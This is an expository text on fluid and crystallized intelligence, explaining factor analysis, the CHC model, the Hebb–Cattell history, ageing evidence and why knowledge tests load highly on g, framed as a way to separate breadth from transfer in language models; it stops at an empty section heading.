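# Fluid and crystallized intelligence as a model for separating breadth from transfer

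## Breadth, transfer and how ability tests are analysed

Psychologists distinguish two broad mental abilities in people, fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid ability (Gf) is reasoning on unfamiliar problems with little help from specific prior knowledge. Crystallized ability (Gc) is the knowledge and skill a person has gained through earlier learning, and the use of them. The psychologist Raymond Cattell first proposed the distinction, and in 1966 he and his student John Horn published a model of human abilities with these two at its centre. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the distinction because people call a machine "general" both when it can do many tasks and when it can cope with new ones, and the distinction seems to separate these two meanings.

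Suppose one test-taker, Ana, has read widely for thirty years. She speaks four languages, can draft a contract and keep a set of accounts, and does well on a quiz in any of these fields. Another, Ben, knows much less. But when both are given a task that neither has practised, such as an unfamiliar card game or a made-up system of musical notation, Ben is ahead by the evening. Which of the two is more generally able?

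The answer depends on which quantity one has in mind. Breadth is how many different tasks a person or system can already do well, and Ana has more of it. Transfer is how well past learning helps on tasks the learner has not practised. Ben does better here, because the few games he knows help him more on the new one. Breadth is fairly easy to measure by sampling many tasks and counting the successes. Transfer is harder to measure because a correct answer does not show whether it came from practice, so the tester has to know what each person has practised. If Ben played a similar card game as a child, his good result on this one would count towards his breadth instead.

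The same question arises when the test-taker is a language model, a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. It produces whole answers by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text. Its parameters are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it calculates these probabilities, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In reasoning training, which comes later, developers reward the model for reaching correct answers through long worked solutions. The parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, but the amount of computation per question can still vary. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, and a model that writes out ten pages of working uses more than one that replies at once. A benchmark is a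 fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models, and it serves roughly the same purpose as an ability test for people.

### From test scores to a general factor

Psychologists usually give people a test battery, a set of different tests that everyone in the sample takes, rather than a single test. In *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) analysed a typical battery, the Hungarian edition of a widely used adult intelligence scale. Its 15 subtests include vocabulary, arithmetic, block design and matrix reasoning (picking the figure that completes a patterned grid). The sample was 1,112 people aged 12 to 90.

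The analyst uses this table of scores to compute correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely people's standing on one test goes with their standing on another. If the correlation is 0, knowing someone's score on the first test does not improve a straight-line prediction of their score on the second. If it is 0.5, people who are one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average on the first test are, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the second.

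Scores on different ability tests nearly always correlate positively, so someone who is above average on one tends to be above average on the rest. This pattern is called the positive manifold. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904, and Schmank and colleagues count it among the best-replicated findings in psychology. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, gives a strong example from PISA, the OECD's international tests of school pupils, where scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9. One could easily imagine mathematics and reading scores correlating negatively instead, because hours a pupil spends on one are hours not spent on the other.

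Spearman summarised the pattern with factor analysis. A factor is a variable that analysts infer from the correlations between tests rather than measure directly. The simplest model treats each test score as the sum of two parts, one that depends on a factor common to all the tests and one that is unique to that test (a special skill it requires, plus measurement error). The correlation between a test and the factor is the test's loading. A factor that summarises what all the tests in a battery share is called the general factor, or g, and a test's loading on it is its g loading.

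The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. Variance measures how spread out the scores are, and "explains" here means only that if we knew where everybody stood on the factor, we could predict that share of the differences in their scores. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, estimate that g typically explains 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Kyllonen gives a wider range, 30–70% of the differences between people on any one test.

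### Why one battery can yield 50% or 62.5%

Such percentages depend on the method as well as the data. Suppose a battery has four tests, and every pair correlates at 0.5.

In factor analysis, if the tests share only one common factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The four tests are interchangeable, so they all have the same loading, and its square must equal their correlation of 0.5. Each test therefore loads √0.5, or about 0.71, on the factor. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 50% of the variance in each test and in the battery as a whole.

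Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which involves no hidden variable. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and the first principal component is the one that accounts for the most total variance. With four interchangeable tests, the weights are equal. The component's eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for, is then the sum of one test's correlations with all four tests, including itself, which is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. The four tests have four units of variance in total, so the component accounts for 2.5 / 4 = 62.5% of it. Each test now has a loading of about 0.79.

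The extra 12.5 points come from the 1 in that sum, the correlation of the test with itself. Half of each test's variance belongs to that test alone, yet the component takes some of it in, because the test is one of the ingredients of the component. Factor analysis replaces the 1 by 0.5, the part of the test that it shares with the others, and the sum becomes 2.0 out of 4, or 50%. This replacement on the diagonal of the correlation table is the only difference between the two calculations, as de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, point out. They also give a general formula for the tidy case in which all loadings are equal. Written in terms of shares, with p for the number of tests, it is:

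component share = factor share + (1 − factor share) / p

The second term shrinks as tests are added and grows as the correlations weaken. A few cases calculated from the formula show how large these effects are.

| Number of tests | Correlation between every pair | Factor share | Component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 50% | 51.3% |
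| 40 | 0.2 | 20% | 22% |

In the third row, four tests with nothing in common still produce a first component that accounts for a quarter of the variance, because the first component can never account for less than one test's worth. With forty tests, the choice of method hardly changes the result. This dependence on the number of tests probably explains why experienced people have disagreed about whether the choice matters. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who often ran both methods on the same data, reported that he never found "more than an iota of difference". But simulation studies reviewed by de Winter and Dodou found component loadings well above the true ones when there were few tests.

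The component share is suitable for describing the scores in hand, but the factor share is better for generalising beyond a particular battery. Adding or dropping a test changes the component loadings of all the other tests. A factor estimates what the tests have in common with further tests of the same kind, so in principle its loadings stay the same when the battery changes. However, factor analysis does not determine each person's factor score uniquely, whereas component scores can be calculated directly from the data.

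Both kinds of figure are commonly published. De Winter and Dodou cite reviews of journals in psychology, education and neighbouring fields in which 40–67% of such exploratory analyses used components and 12–34% used common factors. According to *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence across two meta-analyses, most studies in that literature report the share from the initial eigenvalues. That share mixes common with unique variance, even where the text refers to a "first factor". Published results on people and on language models come from both methods, so a share of 60% in one study and 50% in another may reflect equally strong correlations.

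### The three levels of the CHC model

A single factor rarely explains all the correlations among the tests in a real battery. Vocabulary and general knowledge, for example, tend to correlate more strongly than their g loadings predict. Analysts handle this by adding factors between the tests and g, each shared by only some of the tests.

The most widely used model of these factors is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC). Much of its structure comes from the psychologist John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of some 460 sets of test data collected over most of a century. The model has g at the top and the broad abilities below it. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight of these: Gf, Gc, working memory, learning efficiency, retrieval fluency, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. The narrow abilities are at the bottom, and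 researchers have identified more than 80 of them. For example, induction and quantitative reasoning fall under Gf, while lexical knowledge and listening ability fall under Gc.

The label Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, recounts in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons. Horn rejected g to the end and wanted a model with correlated broad abilities at the top, while Carroll was convinced that a general factor belonged above them. The hierarchy with g at the top is therefore Carroll's version, and McGrew prefers to speak of CHC theories in the plural.

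McGrew also reports an analysis, begun with Carroll in 2003 and finished in 2022, of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. All 46 tests load positively on g, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of them load at 0.50 or higher. Squaring the lowest and highest loadings shows that g explains about 6% of the variance in one test and 74% in another, so ability tests differ widely in how well they indicate general ability. The tests come from the Woodcock-Johnson battery, which was designed around an early form of the same theory, and critics have objected that its data therefore cannot support the theory independently. McGrew accepts that this objection was once reasonable, but replies that a later study of six different batteries, with more than 3,900 people, placed 65 of 66 tests where the model predicts.

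### Differences between people and processes within one

A factor describes how test-takers differ from one another. By itself it does not show that any one test-taker has a corresponding mechanism. If some children in a town go to school and others do not, spelling and arithmetic scores will correlate across the town's children, and a factor analysis will find a common factor even if the two skills share no mental process. If a thousand people had identical abilities, their true scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no g, but none of them would reason any worse as a result.

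McGrew distinguishes psychometric g, the factor obtained by statistical analysis, from theoretical g, which is whatever in the brain might produce that factor. Nobody has yet identified theoretical g. Schmank and colleagues note that g follows mathematically from the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among ability tests, but that this does not make g an explanation of the pattern. Psychologists still dispute whether g causes the correlations or results from them. Conway and colleagues similarly regard the whole CHC hierarchy as an excellent description of how abilities vary together, but deny that it is a psychological theory.

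Direct evidence shows that the two levels can differ. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 work through nine tasks of perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory on about 100 days over six months. They could then compute correlations between tasks both across people, as usual, and across days for each person. A positive correlation across days means that when someone does better than usual on one task, they also tend to do better than usual on the other that day.

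The usual general factor appeared across people but was much weaker within people. The researchers measured it with an index that reaches its maximum of 3 when all nine tasks load equally on the first component. The index was 2.93 across people and averaged 2.08 across the days of one person, falling to 1.06 once they had removed the gradual improvement that comes with practice. The patterns also differed considerably from person to person. For almost all the tasks, the correlations found across people predicted someone's good and bad days no better than guessing that person's own average. The participants were all young adults, and working memory had to stand in for standard reasoning tests, which don't remain valid when repeated a hundred times. Day-to-day fluctuation in performance is also not the same thing as the mechanism behind it. But the result does rule out treating a factor found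 across people as a description of how one mind is organised, and the same caution applies to a factor found across forty language models.

Carroll concluded from decades of factor analysis that two tests that do not correlate probably draw on different processes, but he was much slower to conclude that tests that do correlate draw on the same ones. Kyllonen links high loadings to the transferability of skills, reasoning that two tasks that correlate strongly should have skills in common, so training on one should help with the other. This is plausible, but it infers a change within one learner from differences between people. Kyllonen also notes that coaching on the incidental features of a test raises scores on that test but not on related tests, so tests can correlate without gains on one carrying over to the other. Finding out whether practice on one task transfers to another requires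 training people on the first and then testing them on the second.

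## Fluid and crystallized ability, and the evidence that they differ

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed an earlier version of the distinction usually credited to Cattell, while studying how brain surgery affected people's test scores. Cattell combined the idea with Spearman's general factor and gave it the names still used today. In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) reconstructed this history from the two men's letters and typescripts.

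### Hebb's patients

From 1937 to 1939 Hebb worked at the Montreal Neurological Institute, where he tested patients after surgeons had removed parts of their frontal or temporal lobes to stop epileptic seizures. The most common test of the time, the Stanford-Binet, gave a single IQ score, which often showed no damage. Four patients who had lost their left frontal lobes seemed to have kept their IQ, although only one had taken the test before surgery. Another patient, K.M., lost both frontal lobes, and his IQ rose from 83 to 94. Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield thought that these patients must be impaired in ways the tests could not detect.

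Hebb gave many tests, rather than one, to R.M., a man of 30 who had lost his right temporal lobe eight years earlier. R.M. scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the Stanford-Binet and on tests of vocabulary and sentence completion. He scored below average on non-verbal tests, such as mazes and block patterns, and failed one of them completely. Hebb remarked that R.M.'s IQ score and conversation might have convinced anyone that his intelligence was unimpaired.

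R.M.'s case alone does not show that there are two kinds of intelligence. His surgery was on the right side of the brain, and in most people language depends mainly on the left, so his verbal scores may have held up because the surgery spared the tissue that supports verbal ability.

Hebb found a better argument by comparing early and late injuries. He reported that brain injury in adults usually leaves vocabulary high while other abilities fall, though the pattern reverses if the injury causes aphasia, a loss of language. But people with brain injuries from birth grow up with low verbal and non-verbal scores. If people could build a good vocabulary without the abilities that injury destroys, an early injury should spare vocabulary just as a late one does. Hebb inferred that people need intellectual power to acquire verbal skills but can keep them without it.

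Hebb called the two components intelligence A and intelligence B. A is direct intellectual power, which comes from the maturing of the nervous system, peaks around the start of adolescence and then slowly declines. B, a product of A, consists of lasting changes in how a person perceives and approaches problems. Hebb described part of adult intelligence as a "store of solutions" for common problems. He also warned that the contrast was between the capacity to develop new patterns of response and the functioning of patterns a person already has, not between intelligence and knowledge.

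### How Cattell redefined the two abilities

Hebb presented this theory on 5 September 1941 at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Evanston, Illinois, where Cattell was also speaking. The two had discussed it the evening before. Less than three weeks later, Cattell sent Hebb two pages he planned to add to a paper. In them he proposed that adults have two kinds of ability, "fluid" and "crystallized". Hebb replied that the hypothesis was his own in other words. After several more letters, and after reading Hebb's typescript, Cattell conceded that Hebb had already stated about two-thirds of it. The paper appeared in 1943 with an acknowledgement, which Hebb had helped to edit.

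In that paper Cattell defined fluid ability as a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any elements, "new or old". It increases until adolescence, then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of discrimination that a person established long ago in a particular field. The person formed these habits using fluid ability but no longer needs insight to use them. In his letter to Hebb, Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows the limits of the living process that formed it.

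Cattell's main addition was to identify fluid ability with g, at least among children. Hebb thought that children's abilities correlate (the positive manifold) because they mature at about the same rate, while Cattell thought that a single working ability lay behind them all. This is an early form of the dispute over whether g causes the correlations or results from them.

Brown concludes that the theory was Hebb's idea under new names and should be called the Hebb-Cattell theory. Cattell maintained to the end that he had reached it independently through factor analysis. Horn argued that the two theories differed, because Hebb's A was a physiological potential that no behaviour could measure, whereas fluid and crystallized ability each corresponded to definite kinds of behaviour. Horn has a point, because a theory of test scores has to say which tests measure what. But Cattell himself did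 little to meet this requirement at first, and according to Horn he set the theory aside for twenty years.

### The experiment of 1963

In 1963, Cattell returned to the question of whether one general factor or two lay behind intellectual performance. Spearman's theory had only one, but Cattell's had a second, which should appear if he combined two kinds of test. Culture-fair tests use drawings, such as an unfinished sequence or a patterned grid with a gap, so that the results depend as little as possible on language and schooling. Traditional intelligence tests depend more on culture because they use words and other things that people learn at school or at home.

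Correlations between tests can show that one factor is not enough to explain them. In an invented example, two vocabulary tests, V1 and V2, correlate at 0.64, two figure puzzles, F1 and F2, also correlate at 0.64, and each vocabulary test correlates with each puzzle at 0.32. If one factor explained everything, each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. The V1–V2 correlation times the F1–F2 correlation would then equal the V1–F1 correlation times the V2–F2 correlation, because both would be the product of all four loadings. But the first is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 and the second is 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.10, so one factor cannot produce these correlations.

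If two factors correlate at 0.5 and each test loads 0.8 on its own factor, two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two tests of different kinds at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. A general factor above the two could explain why they correlate, so evidence for two factors is not evidence against g. This is why Carroll could accept Gf and Gc and still put g above them.

A further difficulty with real data is that when an analysis yields two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. The analyst can rotate the factors, just as one can rotate the axes of a graph without moving the points. Analysts usually prefer the rotation with "simple structure", in which each measure loads on few factors and has loadings near zero on the others. In his experiment, Cattell looked for simple structure among the second-level factors, which summarise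 the first-level ones. He included personality measures because variables that have little to do with ability help to show where the ability factors should lie.

Cattell's sample consisted of 277 American boys and girls in the seventh and eighth grades, mostly about 12 to 14 years old. He found two general factors where Spearman's theory would predict one. He identified the first with the crystallized ability that traditional intelligence tests measure and the second with the fluid ability that culture-fair tests measure.

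Horn and Cattell followed this up in 1966 with *Refinement and test of the theory of fluid and crystallized general intelligences*, whose title uses the plural "intelligences", and a year later with a paper on age differences. Humphreys's *Critique of Cattell's "theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence"* (1967) challenged the experiment in the journal that had published it.

The design leaves room for doubt. The culture-fair tests shared a format, so their common factor could partly reflect skill with drawings. The position of the factors also depended on Cattell's choice of rotation. Two school grades are a narrow sample for a theory about adults, especially since, in Cattell's account, fluid ability predominates in childhood and the two abilities become distinct later.

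Later work greatly strengthened the case for more than one factor. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018) note in *Crystallized and fluid intelligence* that in many studies, models with several factors describe the relations among abilities better than a single g does. They also report the opponents' reply that Gf is almost indistinguishable from g in practice, and that Gc then does little more to explain differences between people.

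### What happens with age

If the two abilities are different, they might age differently, and early data suggested that they do. *Cognition in Healthy Aging* recounts that the psychologists Jones and Conrad gave the American army's First World War tests to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. Age made only a small difference to scores in general information, arithmetic, and synonyms and antonyms, but a larger difference to scores in number series and verbal analogies. Vocabulary and analogies both test verbal skill, so the contrast between them suggests that the effect of age depends on whether a person must work out the answer.

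More recent evidence is similar. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* reports that processing speed falls almost in a straight line from early adulthood and the decline in reasoning and memory accelerates, while vocabulary grows until people are in their sixties. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019) estimate that, in cross-sectional data, age correlates at roughly −0.4 to −0.6 with reasoning, visuospatial ability, memory and speed. Squaring these correlations shows that age explains about 16–36% of the variance in such scores.

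Two things complicate this evidence. A cross-sectional study compares people of different ages at one time, so its older participants also grew up in an earlier period, often with less schooling. Tests of fluid ability are also usually timed. Ghisletta and Lecerf describe a 1936 study in which the psychologist Irving Lorge gave eleven tests to 142 adults aged from twenty to over seventy. Scores fell more steeply with age on timed tests than on untimed ones, so some of the apparent loss of reasoning is a loss of speed.

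Following the same people over many years removes the first problem. It also lets researchers test whether people whose reasoning falls fastest gain less vocabulary, or whether the two changes are unrelated. Average scores cannot answer this, even if they show reasoning falling and vocabulary rising. In the invented example below, four people take both kinds of test at 50 and again at 70.

| Person | Change in reasoning score | Change in vocabulary score |
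|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +7 |
| B | −5 | +5 |
| C | −7 | +3 |
| D | −10 | +1 |
| Average | −6 | +4 |

Each person's reasoning declines while their vocabulary grows, and the average curves move apart. Yet the changes in reasoning and vocabulary correlate at almost 1 across people, because those who lose least in reasoning gain most in vocabulary.

*A strong dependency between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities* (2022), by Tucker-Drob, de la Fuente and colleagues, reported "very high" correlations between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities in two long-running studies, one American and one Swedish. The American study tested 5,566 participants, aged 18 to 99 at the start, up to eight times over as many as 18 years. The Swedish study tested 3,320 participants, aged 25 to 95, up to four times over 18 years. These details come from *People with less memory loss in old age gain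 more knowledge*, a summary by the Max Planck Society, the German research organisation to which several of the researchers belong.

An earlier meta-analysis by the same group (Tucker-Drob and colleagues, 2019) found that changes in different abilities go together. On average, a common factor accounted for about 60% of the differences between people in how their abilities changed, and this share rose from about 45% at age 35 to 70% at 85. This fits the hypothesis that abilities are closely tied in childhood, become more distinct as people mature, and grow together again in old age. How separate Gf and Gc look may therefore depend on the age of the sample.

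In the 2022 study, the people who lost the most fluid ability also gained the least knowledge. Many psychologists had inferred from the diverging average curves that people could make up for lost fluid ability with growing knowledge. The result undermines that inference, because the people who most need to compensate gain the least knowledge to do it with. Ulman Lindenberger, one of the researchers, said that the findings call for "a revision of textbook knowledge".

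These results do not show that fluid and crystallized ability are the same thing, since on average fluid ability still falls while crystallized ability rises. They do rule out the idea that the two develop independently. Several mechanisms could link them, and the correlation does not show which is responsible. General brain health might affect both, or people might acquire less knowledge because their fluid ability has declined, as investment theory would predict.

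Researchers on ageing also tend to use "fluid" broadly. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* counts speed, memory and abstract reasoning as fluid abilities, and notes that some traditions reserve the term for reasoning. The Max Planck Society's summary gives memory as its example of a fluid ability. People need memory to learn words, so it is not surprising that losing memory is strongly linked to gaining less vocabulary. The result therefore shows less about reasoning on unfamiliar problems than the word "fluid" might suggest.

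### The same item for different people

All of this evidence comes from tests that researchers labelled fluid or crystallized in advance. The labels seem natural for a vocabulary list and a patterned grid, but single items can be much harder to classify.

Horn himself supplied a good example. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe each. Half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x and write

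x + 2 × ½(100 − x) = 100.

A boy who has never learned algebra might reason that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, which averages one each, the same as the one-legged patients, so the 100 patients wear 100 shoes. Horn counted solving the puzzle with algebra as crystallized ability and reasoning like the boy's as fluid ability. A third test-taker might simply remember the answer from seeing the puzzle last year. All three would write "100" and get the same score, so the score doesn't show which method each one used.

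Changing the numbers helps somewhat. Suppose 20 patients have one leg and a quarter of the others are barefoot. The answer is now 20 + 60 × 2 = 140, and someone who remembers only "100" will get it wrong. But both the algebra student and the boy can adapt their methods, so the new version still doesn't separate learned algebra from fresh reasoning. Hebb observed in 1942 that learning to solve a problem takes more intellectual effort than solving further problems of the same kind. By his tenth such puzzle, the boy has a trick, which is a crystallized skill that his own reasoning produced.

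Vocabulary items can also require reasoning. A diver may know what "subaqueous" means, while someone who has never seen the word may recall "submarine" and "aquarium" and infer that it means "under water". The second person needs both knowledge of the word's parts and the reasoning to combine them, so the item measures a mixture of abilities. Such mixtures are common. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* gives the example of word-fluency tasks, in which people name as many words as they can from a category. A large vocabulary helps, but so does searching it quickly.

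The same item can also measure different things at different ages. A five-year-old asked how many legs three dogs and two hens have between them may have to picture the animals and count, and finding a way to do this is a real problem for the child. An adult multiplies and adds automatically. Cattell allowed for this in 1943 when he wrote that intelligence tests measure the combined result of both abilities at every age, with fluid ability predominating in children and crystallized ability setting the peaks of performance in adults.

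Cattell had also put a person's history into a formula. In 1941 he and two colleagues wrote a test performance P as a sum:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

Here G is the part of general ability that comes from genes, and dG is the part that comes from the environment. The terms f and fv are fluctuations in ability and in motivation, e is measurement error, and K stands for special abilities. The term c is how close a person's cultural training is to the culture in which the test is expressed, and t is how familiar the person is with tests. Both depend on how the person's past matches the test, so neither has a value until one knows who is taking it. When the three researchers compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, the one Cattell had designed to be culture-free ranked only second in freedom from cultural influence.

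Treating a score on such a test as a measure of innate ability ignores these two terms and can do harm. Brown notes that Cattell used his theories and tests to support a programme of racial segregation and eugenics. In 1997, controversy over these views delayed a lifetime achievement award from the American Psychological Foundation, and Cattell eventually withdrew his name.

Experience also influences performance on unfamiliar tasks. Hebb designed a maze test of problem solving for rats and used it to compare rats reared in an enriched home environment with rats reared in laboratory cages. Upbringing significantly altered their scores. Scores on a fluid test will therefore reflect some transfer from past learning.

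Strictly, whether an item measures fluid or crystallized ability depends on how the person gets the answer, given what they have already learned.

Calling a test fluid or crystallized describes how people in a particular population usually solve it. A patterned grid is a fluid test in a group where hardly anyone has practised such grids, and a vocabulary list is a crystallized test in a group whose members have had a similar chance to come across the words. Factor loadings also depend on the group's background, because they are estimated from a particular sample. A label that holds for the group can be wrong for a person with a very different past. For example, a puzzle enthusiast who has worked through five hundred grids uses an acquired skill on the next one.

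## Which tests measure general ability best

Among the broad abilities of the CHC model, fluid ability (Gf) lies closest to the general factor, g, which supports choosing a reasoning test when there is time for only one test. But among single tests, vocabulary and general knowledge often have the highest g loadings (correlations with g), even though a vocabulary test seems to measure only what people remember. The two findings look contradictory, and some psychologists call them a paradox.

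### The broad ability closest to g

In 1984 Jan-Eric Gustafsson fitted a hierarchical model to a set of test scores and found that fluid intelligence (Gf) correlated perfectly with general ability (g). To check such a result, analysts fit the model twice, once with the loading of Gf on g free to vary and once with it fixed at 1. If the second model does not fit noticeably worse, the data give no reason to treat Gf and g as different.

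*Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020) was the broadest test of this kind. It is the six-battery study that McGrew cites in defence of the CHC model. It found g and Gf statistically indistinguishable among people aged 6 to 18.

Other results are less clear. Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson (2007), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, report that Carroll did not find a perfect correlation between Gf and g when he reanalysed the 1984 data, but came close to one in other data in 2003. Their own study covered about 3,570 applicants for vocational training in Sweden. Gf loaded 0.83 on g in the whole sample, but 0.98 or 0.99 within each of three groups defined by where people had gone to school. Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson take the difference as support for investment theory, Cattell's claim that crystallized ability comes from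 applying fluid ability to learning.

One of Horn's objections to g was that it is a blend of whatever abilities a test battery includes, so different batteries yield different blends. If g is the same as Gf, that would also answer this objection, because g's meaning would stay fixed when the battery changes.

### Culture load and the loadings of single tests

Among single tests, those of knowledge tend to measure general ability best. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* reports how strongly 15 tests from Project Talent, a large American survey of high-school students, load on a single general factor. Vocabulary and reading comprehension have the highest loadings, at 0.85, and a test of visualising shapes in two dimensions has the lowest, at 0.46.

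In *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013) looked for a general rule behind such results. They measured each test's culture load, the degree to which it depends on a particular language and culture, by the percentage of items that test developers had changed when adapting a Wechsler scale, a standard intelligence battery, for 13 countries. The developers had changed 35% of the vocabulary items and 22% of the general knowledge items, but only 1% of the items in Block Design, where people copy patterns with coloured blocks, and none in Digit Span, where people repeat strings of numbers.

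Across the 11 subtests, a subtest's culture load correlated with the share of variance it has in common with general intelligence, at 0.82 in the children's version and 0.83 in the adults' version. The subtests that depended most on culture were therefore usually the best measures of general intelligence.

However, the 11 subtests included no matrix test. The closest to a test of abstract reasoning was Similarities, in which people explain what two words have in common, so it also depends on vocabulary. The subtests with little culture load mostly involved pictures, blocks, copying symbols at speed and repeating digits. The correlation shows that knowledge tests do better than these subtests, but it is little evidence of how knowledge tests compare with matrices. Kan and colleagues also analysed 42 subtests, including matrices, taken by 126 pairs of adult twins raised apart. They classified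 the tests as culture-loaded or not in several ways, and each time the culture-loaded tests tended to share more variance with g.

A culture-loaded test measures general ability well only if everyone has had some chance to learn the material. The Project Talent battery's test of advanced high-school mathematics depends heavily on schooling, but it loaded only 0.55. Probably few of the students had taken the relevant courses, so their scores depended more on coursework than on general ability.

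The advantage of knowledge tests over reasoning tests is also often small. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* examines the French edition of the Wechsler children's scale. In one of its analyses, vocabulary loaded 0.70 on the general factor and matrix reasoning loaded 0.65. The highest loading, 0.73, was for a memory test in which children hear a mix of letters and digits and repeat them in order.

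### How both findings can be true

In a hierarchical model, g is connected to tests through broad abilities. If a test depends on only one broad ability, its g loading is that ability's loading on g multiplied by the test's loading on the ability. A test can therefore load highly on g even when its broad ability loads less strongly on g than others do, provided the test measures that ability very well.

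Suppose Gf is identical to g, so it loads 1.00 on g, and a matrix test loads 0.65 on Gf. The matrix test's g loading is 1.00 × 0.65 = 0.65. Suppose Gc loads only 0.85 on g, but a vocabulary test loads 0.88 on Gc. The vocabulary test's g loading is 0.85 × 0.88 = 0.75, higher than the matrix test's.

Real data look much like this. In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) calculated g loadings for the 12 subtests that measure only Gf and the 12 that measure only Gc by multiplying the paths in the model of Caemmerer and colleagues. They corrected the results for reliability, the share of a test's variance that is not measurement error. In the last two rows of the table, the loadings on the broad ability are the average g loading divided by the broad ability's loading on g.

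| | Broad ability on g | Test on broad ability | Test on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented matrix test | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Invented vocabulary test | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Average of 12 fluid tests | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average of 12 crystallized tests | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The answer to the question of which tests are best then depends on how many tests one can give. Assume that the tests of each kind all load equally on their broad ability and have nothing else in common. If each loads λ, the average of n tests correlates with the broad ability at

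√(nλ² / (1 + (n − 1)λ²)).

This rises towards 1 as n grows, because what is specific to each test counts for less in the average. Multiplying it by the broad ability's loading on g gives the correlation between the average and g. The real loadings above give the following results.

| Number of tests averaged | Fluid tests | Crystallized tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
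| 4 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

One crystallized test measures g better than one fluid test, but two fluid tests together measure it slightly better than two crystallized tests. Adding more crystallized tests soon stops helping, because their average cannot correlate with g more strongly than Gc itself does, and that correlation is 0.81.

The usual hierarchical models can accommodate the higher g loadings of crystallized tests. Sarraf and colleagues consider these loadings an anomaly for such models, but obtained them by multiplying the paths of one. The pattern still needs an explanation, because multiplying the paths does not show why each reasoning test measures Gf so much less well than each knowledge test measures Gc.

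### Why single reasoning tests fall short

The simplest possible explanation for the advantage of knowledge tests is that they are more reliable. Measurement error lowers a test's correlation with everything, including g. Longer tests usually contain less error, and someone can answer dozens of vocabulary items in the time it takes to solve a few hard puzzles. But reliability explains at most part of the gap, since both Kan and colleagues and Sarraf and colleagues corrected for it and still found the advantage.

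A better explanation is that each reasoning test is narrow. In the French analysis, the general factor explained 49% of the variance in vocabulary scores, a verbal factor explained 27%, and 23% was unique to the test. For matrix reasoning, the general factor explained 43%, the factor for fluid reasoning and working memory explained only 3%, and 51% was unique to the test. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability* found something similar. When five factors were extracted from ten subtests, four pairs of tests, including the two verbal tests, each formed its own factor. The two fluid tests, matrices and a puzzle about balancing scales, had too little in common to form one.

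Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson describe a Swedish study that split each test into halves to separate measurement error from skill specific to that test. Variance that the two halves share with each other but not with any other test can't be random error. This specific variance was substantially larger for reasoning and spatial tests than for verbal tests. It lowers a test's loading on g, but it doesn't affect the loading of Gf on g, because Gf contains only what several reasoning tests share.

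A vocabulary test could plausibly measure general ability better than a matrix test because its content is more varied. Every item in a matrix test uses the same kind of material, so any special skill with that material affects the whole score. People learn the words in a vocabulary test in many different parts of their lives, and what helped someone learn one word may have had little to do with how they learned another. The average across words therefore depends more on what was common to all that learning.

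Investment theory explains why knowledge is related to g at all. People learn most words by inferring their meaning from context, so a large vocabulary partly reflects years of successful reasoning. In 2011, Kan and colleagues concluded that Gc is a statistical summary of acquired knowledge rather than a separate capacity. But the direct evidence for investment theory is mixed, and it does not alone explain why a record of past reasoning should be a better indicator of g than reasoning measured today.

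### How the ranking depends on the battery and the model

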